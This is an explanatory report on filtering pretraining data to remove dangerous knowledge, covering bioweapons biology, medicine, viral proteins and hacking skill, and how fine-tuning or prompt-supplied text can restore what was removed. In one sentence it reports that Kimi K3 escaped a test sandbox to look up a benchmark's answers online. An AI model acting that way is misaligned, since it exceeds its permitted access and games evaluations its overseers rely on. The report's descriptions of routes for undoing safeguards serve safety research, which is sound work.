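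Older accounts are also hard to classify. When Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on historical books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". A Victorian front page about an uprising might well have all three. They also had Llama 3.1 score texts for violence from 0 to 3, where 0 includes objective reports and 3 is for open calls to violence, but the model was still very sensitive to any description of a violent event.

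Quotation causes another kind of mistake. Philosophers distinguish using words to assert something from mentioning them, for example to report or rebut what someone else said. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models make this distinction in replies that argue against hate speech. GPT-4 classified 20% of the replies as using the hateful language they were rebutting. When the researchers asked only whether each reply was hate speech, it misclassified 9%. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and newer models may make fewer even without the explanation.

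These results suggest that descriptive accounts are most likely to be wrongly flagged as harmful when they quote attackers at length or describe violence in detail. Trial records, human rights reports, survivors' testimony and studies of propaganda often do both. Short encyclopedia entries and routine institutional writing are less likely to be flagged. No model in the Bluesky study flagged any of 1,000 posts from news organizations, universities, governments and charities, though few of those posts probably described an attack.

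### Whose speech do filters remove?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers have used on pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged.

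The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so at least one system had to be wrong about each of those, and these percentages can't be read as error rates for a typical corpus. The students also disagreed with each other fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Keep" didn't always mean "harmless", either. The students would have kept some escort advertisements because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. They wanted to keep 54 sentences for their political viewpoint and 76 for their practical information, a category that could also include a manual for an attack.

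The audit also found differences between groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list matched 61% of those that mention women and 47% of those that mention men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 77% and 49%. The largest gap was for Central America, where Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, classified 96% of sentences mentioning the region as unsafe, compared with 26% for other regions.

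The same sexual word list had matched 99% of those sentences, and many of them probably came from pornography or sex advertisements. The figure is therefore little evidence of how a filter would treat Central American history, such as an account of El Salvador's civil war. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, an earlier study by two members of the same team, measured losses from unfiltered text and found smaller ones. The sexual word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

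For conflict, the harm that filters miss may be more important. All four filters look for slurs, abuse or sexual language. The guardrails labelled as unsafe thousands of sentences that no filter had flagged, including some in the categories of weapons and illegal acts. Guardrails also make many mistakes, so this isn't a count of missed harm. But a calmly written bomb manual without slurs or sexual words would probably pass all four filters, while an angry survivor's testimony might not. Quality filters don't solve this problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, one quality filter deleted 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

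Ball and Hackemann point out that filtering public data affects the models of other developers who train on it, so a bias in one public corpus can also spread.

### Topic, stance and instructions

A manual and a history of the same attack share a topic, so a topic filter can't separate them, and finer categories don't help. Wettig and colleagues also had a program group web pages by overall similarity, without preset categories. These groups overlapped with topic at 0.46 and with format at 0.13, on the same scale that put the overlap between topic and format at 0.10. Dividing the pages into 576 groups instead of 24 barely changed the result. Such comparisons depend mostly on names and subject words. A history of the 1995 Tokyo subway attack may name sarin on every page, while instructions for making it may name it once, so a filter based on how often the name occurs would rank the history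 as more dangerous.

To tell harmful documents from benign ones, a filter would have to judge what each text is for and whether a reader could act on it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether four language models can judge such features separately. Each model was asked whether a text had harmful wording, whether its author had harmful intent, and whether it contained usable instructions. The last two correspond roughly to glorifying and instructional accounts.

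The models overreacted to wording and often confused intent with instructions. For example, Llama 3.1 flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" for both, though it shows violent intent and contains no instructions. When the correct answers for intent and instructions differed, the models got both right in 6% to 17% of cases in a set of chatbot conversations and 22% to 53% in three other datasets. The correct answers came from fixed rules applied to another model's ratings, so they can be disputed, but five people who checked 200 examples mostly agreed with them.

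To judge stance, a classifier has to work out who is speaking and whether the writer endorses what is said, which may take the whole document. Mendu and colleagues' small classifier reads at most 1,024 tokens, so if a trial record opens with several pages of confession, it will not reach the verdict. Detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes help. In the Bluesky study, giving models such rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

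Whether a developer needs to judge purpose depends on what the filter is for. If the aim is to stop a model from learning to praise attacks, stance is the main thing to look for. If the aim is to withhold knowledge, stance hardly matters, and the filter would have to delete a bomb recipe from a court record as well as from a manual. A filter for instructions would also have a clearer target, because people find instructions easier to recognize than intent. In Zhang and colleagues' check, pairs of annotators agreed on 83% of judgments about instructions and 71% of those about intent.

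## Does removing instructions keep a model from learning them?

A filter that finds most of the instructions in a corpus may not keep the information from a model. The model can learn the same facts from documents the filter missed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it on the deleted text or paste that text into a prompt. Researchers have tested all three possibilities in biology and medicine, but not with accounts of attacks.

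### A model without weapons-related biology

The most thorough test is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to stop models from learning the biology covered by the WMDP benchmark.

They built their filter from scientific papers that WMDP's makers had marked as relevant to biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the weapons-related papers and the rest in general biology papers. The list still included many ordinary medical terms, such as "microcephaly" and "memory B cells". A program flagged every document with two or more of the terms. A classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then clear the flagged documents it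 classified as harmless.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it deleted 4.96%. Most of the deleted pretraining documents were probably harmless. In another version, the classifier checked the flagged pretraining documents and, at a threshold of 0.5, marked only about one in nine for deletion, or 0.94% of the corpus. The researchers accepted the unnecessary deletions because they were more worried about missing harmful documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

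They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They repeated some of the remaining text in the filtered datasets to make up for the deletions, so every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

Models can exploit patterns in the answer options of WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other models all answered the same third or so of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers dropped those questions, which left 868. They also used a fill-in test, in which the model reads only the question and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Guessing scores 25% on this test too.

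| Filter | Multiple choice | Fill-in | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the fill-in test, both filters reduced the model's score to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from general biology knowledge or from tricks for spotting the right option. The gap of about 10 points between the filtered and unfiltered models remained after the researchers trained both on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the test format alone doesn't explain it.

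The weak filter caused no measured loss elsewhere. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the four-test average by half a point. But as with Anthropic's filter, none of the general tests covers the history of such weapons. Some of that history even counts as dangerous knowledge on WMDP. One of its questions is about why microbiologists and historians find it hard to distinguish natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. A model that had learned this from a history book would score as slightly more dangerous.

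### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's 24,453 weapons-related papers, which its makers had used to write the exam questions. They trained for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

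The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes as it processes the text. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated (orthogonal) to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, scoring better on multiple choice and worse on the fill-in test.

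Filtering and circuit breaking differed much more after fine-tuning. A small amount of training on the biology papers brought the circuit-broken model back to the unfiltered model's level. Even training on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology undid the protection, so a user could remove it by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

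Filtering worked much less well when the prompt contained the missing facts. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of one of the weapons-related papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. They had evidently kept enough general ability to understand and use facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking blocked this because it interferes with any processing of the subject, and models with both protections withstood more kinds of attack than models with only one. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

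An assistant that can search the web may well find such a text by itself. EleutherAI's account of *Deep Ignorance* notes that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a library of dual-use documents.

### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The researchers have doubts about this themselves. They point out that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

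*Deep Ignorance* suggests that good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous material. A collection of dangerous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble. The researchers fine-tuned their models on 80,000 of the deleted documents that the classifier had scored as most suspicious. This restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from expert-chosen papers, so scraping the web for whatever a filter would have removed may be a poor substitute for knowing what to look for. But the researchers expect the gap to shrink if an attacker has all the deleted text, and they say it is poorly understood how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect.

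EleutherAI therefore calls the filtered models "tamper-resistant" and avoids the stronger term "tamper-robust". It hopes this resistance will be enough to stop people who lack data, a much more modest goal than stopping a government laboratory.

The result also depends on how a developer filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. It's hard to work out why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they found it.

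### Deleting words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and misses harmful passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried deleting individual tokens instead. They wanted to remove medicine while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. They chose medicine because models small enough for their budget can learn a measurable amount of it.

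Their classifier scores each token using the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. It should mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word. A method called loss masking lets the model read the marked tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Another method, called removal, replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

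Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering at many settings, deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. This is encouraging for mixed texts like Marighella's *Minimanual*. But medical passages usually contain medical words, while instructions for an ambush may consist almost entirely of ordinary words, so the instructions would probably be harder for a classifier to detect.

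After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as chance on two medical exams. Filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology but not in other subjects. They often answered common health questions with nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford found that token removal caused a "7,000-fold compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model would if trained with an estimated one seven-thousandth of the computing.

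This may be easier to understand as a difference in model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Rathi and Radford increased the two together, so compute grew with about the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as capable in medicine as an ordinary model with 21 million. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so document filtering left it comparable to an ordinary model with about 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extending a trend line below the range of sizes tested, and its exact value shouldn't be taken too seriously.

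The slowdown grew with scale because filtered models gained less from extra training. An unfiltered model's error on medical text falls roughly as a × C^(−α), where C is the computing used to train it and a and α are constants. A filtered model's error falls as b × C^(−β), with β smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

The exponent on C is positive whenever β is smaller than α, so the slowdown grows with C. For example, if β were half of α, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown 10 times as large.

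The likely reason is that a larger unfiltered model is trained on more medical text and learns more from it, while a larger filtered model is trained on more text but very little of it is medical. Document filtering keeps medical sentences in documents that are mostly about other subjects, so the model has more to learn from. This would explain why document filtering caused a much smaller slowdown.

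The trend could reverse in models much larger than these. Rathi and Radford worry that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful given in a prompt. They want experiments with models of more than 7 billion parameters, a size that is still small by current standards.

### What happens when the filter misses something

Some evidence suggests that missing even a few documents can weaken a filter's effect on what a model learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. Since they knew the language of every story, they could choose exactly how many Spanish stories got past the filter. Letting even a few through quickly made the models better at Spanish.

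Rathi and Radford found something similar when they deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels. The first few errors did the most damage, and later ones mattered less and less. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. A model can also learn from very short passages that a filter misses, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

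Shilov and colleagues proposed a method that is less affected by missed documents than filtering is. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as being about that subject may adjust only the reserved part. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to adjust mainly the reserved part, so this step also removes much of what the model learned from that text. On Wikipedia text, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same level of general ability, but required about 6% more computing. The largest model they tested had only 254 million parameters.

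### Relearning viral proteins for under $80

Even when filtering misses almost nothing, fine-tuning can restore the removed subject with little compute. Maiwald and colleagues found this with protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words and help scientists predict how proteins behave. They removed viral proteins, which takes far less guesswork than removing dangerous web pages because public databases record which organism each protein comes from.

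The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and filtering again had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would change a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on viral proteins rose only 36% as much for models trained without viral proteins as it did for unfiltered models. Accuracy on other proteins rose 99% as much.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

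The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. On the mutation test, filtering made almost no difference for the influenza family. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering had less ability to remove for other viruses. A developer who checks only an average score could therefore miss that a filter did nothing about a particular threat.

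### Using the deleted text to make relearning harder

Text removed by filtering is normally discarded, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of it in training. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained models on the rest. An ordinary training step adjusts a model's parameters to make the text more predictable. After every 50 of these, they added one step that made the most strongly medical part of the removed text less predictable.

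They then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one trained with DETER needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, DETER only tripled the number of tokens needed. General ability hardly declined, though DETER reduced performance in biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

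Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these are small amounts of text. At about three words for every four tokens, 0.10 million tokens is less than one ordinary book, and 2.09 million is about 16 books. An attacker with the right books could quickly undo either protection.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested teaching models false information. Claude rewrote the weapons-related papers with plausible errors or obvious nonsense, and these versions were added to midtraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the exam. The paper suggests that even false biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

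### Why the estimates of relearning differ so much

The studies give very different answers about how much text it takes to restore a removed subject.

| Study | Removed subject | Test of recovery | Text needed for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Weapons-related biology | Exam questions | Incomplete after about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens |
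| Shilov and colleagues, filtering only | Biology | Predicting Wikipedia articles on biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |

Model size and the strictness of the filter explain some of this, but the test probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi's models, including the unfiltered one, had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up on medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on similar biology articles, so a filtered model had to learn the biology to catch up.

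Filtering's advantage over post-training methods also varies. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a related post-training method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. Filtering was harder to undo in each comparison, but none of these ratios represents its strength in general.

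### Rare facts and common methods

None of these studies removed accounts of terrorism, so their results may not apply to such accounts. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics and simple propensities such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* suggests one reason is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents.

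The science of biological and chemical weapons fits that description fairly well. Someone trying to make a nerve agent needs exact facts about chemicals and conditions, and can't work them out from general knowledge. Relatively few documents contain those facts, and most use technical words that a filter can look for. Even so, filtering real weapons text has had modest results. Chen and colleagues' filter at Anthropic lowered accuracy on weapons questions by only about three percentage points, in a model that knew little about the subject to begin with.

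Filtering may work less well for simpler attacks, because news reports, court rulings, official inquiries and novels have described stabbings, shootings, arson and vehicle attacks many thousands of times. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the relevant documents, about what the *Deep Ignorance* word list managed on its test set. If only 10 documents in a corpus contain a fact, the filter will probably catch them all, but if 100,000 contain it, about 2,000 will remain. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the number of copies matters more than their share of the corpus, so 2,000 may be enough for a model to learn the fact.

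The crudest methods of attack involve hardly any instructions that a filter could remove. A model trained on ordinary text about cars and crowds can infer that driving a car into a crowd would kill people. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter would correctly pass as harmless, but in this case they surely can. Much of the help a model could give with a simple attack, such as planning a journey or drawing up a timetable, also relies on skills developers want it to have.

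Homemade explosives are somewhere in between, because the exact recipes are specialized but parts of them appear in chemistry textbooks, mining manuals and trial records. A filter strict enough to remove the knowledge would hurt historians of terrorism much more than a virology filter hurts historians of medicine. Token filtering might reduce this harm by removing quantities and steps from a court ruling while keeping the rest. None of these studies tested this on explosives, and it would depend on a classifier recognizing instructions written in ordinary words.

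The same distinction affects how long the protection lasts, because fine-tuning and open-book attacks both require the missing text. Deleting a widely described method from the corpus achieves little, since a person or an assistant with web access can find it with an ordinary search. Rare and technical material is harder to collect and harder for a beginner to recognize, so removing it makes more sense, particularly if publishers and laboratories also restrict access to the originals. Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to either the models or the data for much the same reason.

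The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses for open-weight models, but it warns that research hasn't yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. To study this for terrorism without collecting bomb-making instructions, researchers could start with several harmless technical procedures that range from rare to common on the web. They could remove each one from a corpus with the same filter, train a model on what is left, and ask experts whether the model can still give working instructions. This would show how common a method can be before filtering stops being useful.

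## Can hacking skill be filtered out?

Breaking into a program depends more on skill and less on rare facts than making a nerve agent does. An attacker reads the code, works out how it behaves, and looks for an input the programmer didn't plan for. A model might learn to do this from ordinary programming, even if its developer deleted every hacking guide from the training data.

The most direct evidence comes from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and published exploit-writing scores with and without the removal.

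### Finding a flaw and fixing one

Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of up to 64 characters and then copies in whatever the user types. A longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. A programmer trying to fix this and an attacker trying to use it both have to notice that nothing checks the length. Their work differs only after that, when the programmer adds a check and the attacker tries to turn the overwriting into control of the program. This last step, writing an exploit, often means getting past protections built into the operating system, and it takes some knowledge that ordinary programmers rarely need.

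Public code reveals many flaws, because many projects publish every change they make. A change that adds a missing length check, for example, shows where the flaw was. A filter that removed all such changes would delete much of the record of how people fix software. The malware scan of The Stack v2 removed malicious programs but left the bug fixes.

Models can also learn to hack through practice. In reinforcement learning for coding, a model writes a program, and the training system runs it and rewards the model if it works. An exploit is just as easy to check, because it either gives control of the target or doesn't. A model can therefore improve at hacking by trial and error, without training on text about it. Learning to make nerve agents this way would be harder, because the recipes are harder to check.

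Even ordinary tasks may reward hacking. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. If such a trick earned a reward during training, the model would be practising intrusion on a task unrelated to security.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

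Moonshot apparently didn't filter the pretraining corpus. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a Korean summary of the release, reports that K3.1 Pro started from the same base as K3, without new pretraining, so the model had probably already been trained on whatever hacking guides and security advisories K3's corpus contained. This is an important difference from *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter kept dangerous biology out of pretraining as well.

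Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. The tasks use real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the Node.js programming platform and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string as proof. It has three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or how much text it generates.

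To isolate the effect of the removal, Moonshot compared two versions built the same way, one with the security material and one without it. The table also includes Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column assumes that the test has 21 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Number solved, if there are 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
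| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, to 47.7.

### How much did the removal achieve?

All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test could have a multiple of 21 tasks, but if it has 21, the scores with and without the security material differ by only two tasks. Two builds of equal ability could easily differ by that much through luck. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be luck. So we can be fairly confident that the released model is far better than K3 at writing exploits, but not that removing the security material made it worse.

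On the other hand, the score may understate the effect of the removal, because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt would solve 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks within three. The published scores would then correspond to a success rate per attempt of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the unfiltered one. By this measure, the removal undid a little over a quarter of the gain over K3. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative.

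The same calculation suggests that the removal would do little to hinder a patient attacker. With a fourth attempt, the released model would solve about 89% of the tasks, nearly as many as the unfiltered version solved in three.

Moonshot aimed only to limit its model's hacking skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version doesn't. Moonshot may have had other reasons too, since a week earlier the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

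Moonshot removed the security text and the security tasks together, so the comparison can't show which removal mattered. Testing that would take two more versions, one with only the text removed and one with only the tasks removed. If the skill comes mostly from practice on the tasks, other developers could keep advisories in the corpus and leave only exploit-writing out of reinforcement learning.

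The test is also narrower than hacking as a whole. As Antipov notes, a score of 81% doesn't mean the model can break into eight programs out of ten, because each task supplies a known flaw and a hint. Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software is harder, and so is moving through a network without being noticed.

### Could someone restore the skill?

Anyone can try to restore what Moonshot tried to weaken, because Moonshot has published the model's weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company released them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November. Antipov wrote before the release that nobody yet knew how hard the restoration would be.

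Hacking skill is probably easier to restore than weapons-related biology. The base model probably learned about security in pretraining, so further training would partly revive old knowledge. The missing text is also easy to find on public websites. An attacker could also do without the text and build practice tasks from published bug fixes, with a program to check whether each exploit works.

The main obstacle is the model's size. Fine-tuning 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware, and reinforcement learning also requires running the model many times on long tasks. A criminal group might find that too expensive, but a government wouldn't. Stronger suppression during pretraining might raise the cost further. Glarou and Jaggi mention cyber misuse as one reason for developing DETER, but they tested it on medicine, which requires many specific facts. It may work less well for a skill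 that a model can relearn by practice.

An attacker may be able to put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. Filtered biology models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones when given the missing facts this way, and a strong coding model could probably use an exploit write-up in much the same way. K3.1 Pro can process a million tokens at once, enough for about 100 hacking write-ups of the average length in Suryanto and colleagues' collection.

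### Outside tests

The best outside test of the released model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It uses cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks built by experts, where a model must carry out a multi-step attack from start to finish. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on three new ranges with stronger defenses than its earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, represents the best closed models of that time.

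One range, Doing Life, simulates a small company's network. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that every machine on it runs real-time antivirus software and that weaker ways of logging in are disabled. Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one try is too small to show which model is better, but the result shows that a freely available model can sometimes break into a network with basic defenses. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Neither model completed the hardest range.

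AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it ran Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. Moonshot's removal may have affected Kimi's skill, but it didn't make Kimi refuse to attack.

These results compare models from two different companies, so they don't measure the effect of the removal. They give some support to Moonshot's claim that its model isn't ahead of the best closed ones, since the model roughly matched one released four months earlier. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, and it thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same.

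### Does hacking skill follow from coding skill?

Moonshot's results partly support the idea that hacking skill comes with general coding skill. The released model's score rose by 47.7 points even though the company had removed the security material it could find from midtraining and reinforcement learning. The most likely cause is more practice at general coding and long tasks. Maier goes further, writing that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the skill came from broad coding data. That claim may be right for the released version, but it is too strong for the unfiltered version, which was trained on security tasks. Even in the released version, general practice could have taught the model to use security knowledge it already had from pretraining, in which case a model that had never read about security might have gained less.

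Kimi K3 is evidence that hacking skill can lag behind general ability. It did well on general benchmarks, but a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found it far behind on hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gap.

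The Decoder suggests that K3's training data may explain why it is good at general coding but weak at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little on attacks. If so, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident. But the accusation concerns a dispute between rivals, and nobody has tested the explanation by training a model both ways. K3 may simply have had too little practice at long tasks. Any protection was also temporary, since the next version was far better at exploits.

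### What the WMDP questions measure

Researchers have tried to remove hacking knowledge from finished models more often than from training data, usually testing the results with the cyber questions in WMDP. Those questions are a poor measure of the skill that worries people. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 study of defenses against misuse, checked 128 of them by hand and classified 20 as harmless, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions. The study's model started at 58% accuracy. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%, so a perfect removal wouldn't bring the score down to the 25% expected from guessing.

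Many of the questions also have little to do with any particular document. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes a method for making a finished model forget chosen text, compares the cyber questions with the documents used for the removal. A keyword search suggested that the documents covered 46% of the questions. The researchers checked five of the matches, found that only one involved the same knowledge, and estimated the real share at 10% to 15%. Five is a tiny sample, but the estimate fits their other results. Methods that target the documents lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points, while those that disrupt a model's reasoning about the whole subject lowered it much more but also damaged answers that the model had not learned from the documents.

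This is what we would expect if the score mostly reflects general understanding of computers, but *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its experiments, hacking knowledge was harder to suppress inside a model than knowledge of biology or chemistry. Much of the gap with biology arose because the model knew fewer of the cyber answers to begin with, so there was less to suppress. Among questions the model could already answer, suppression worked about equally well for cyber and biology. Chemistry was unusually easy to suppress.

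The study also tested whether losses on the cyber questions tracked losses in general knowledge more closely than losses on the other subjects did. They didn't; the measured difference was −0.032 (95% confidence interval −0.129 to 0.053). This counts against the broad claim that hacking knowledge is unusually closely connected to everything else a model knows. It is weaker evidence about exploit-writing, which the questions don't test. The result also comes from changing a finished model, not from removing text before training.

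A better experiment would train small coding models from scratch with and without security text, give half of each group security tasks in reinforcement learning, and then test them all on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. If removing the text hurt fixing as much as exploiting, there would be little point in filtering it.

### What defenders would lose

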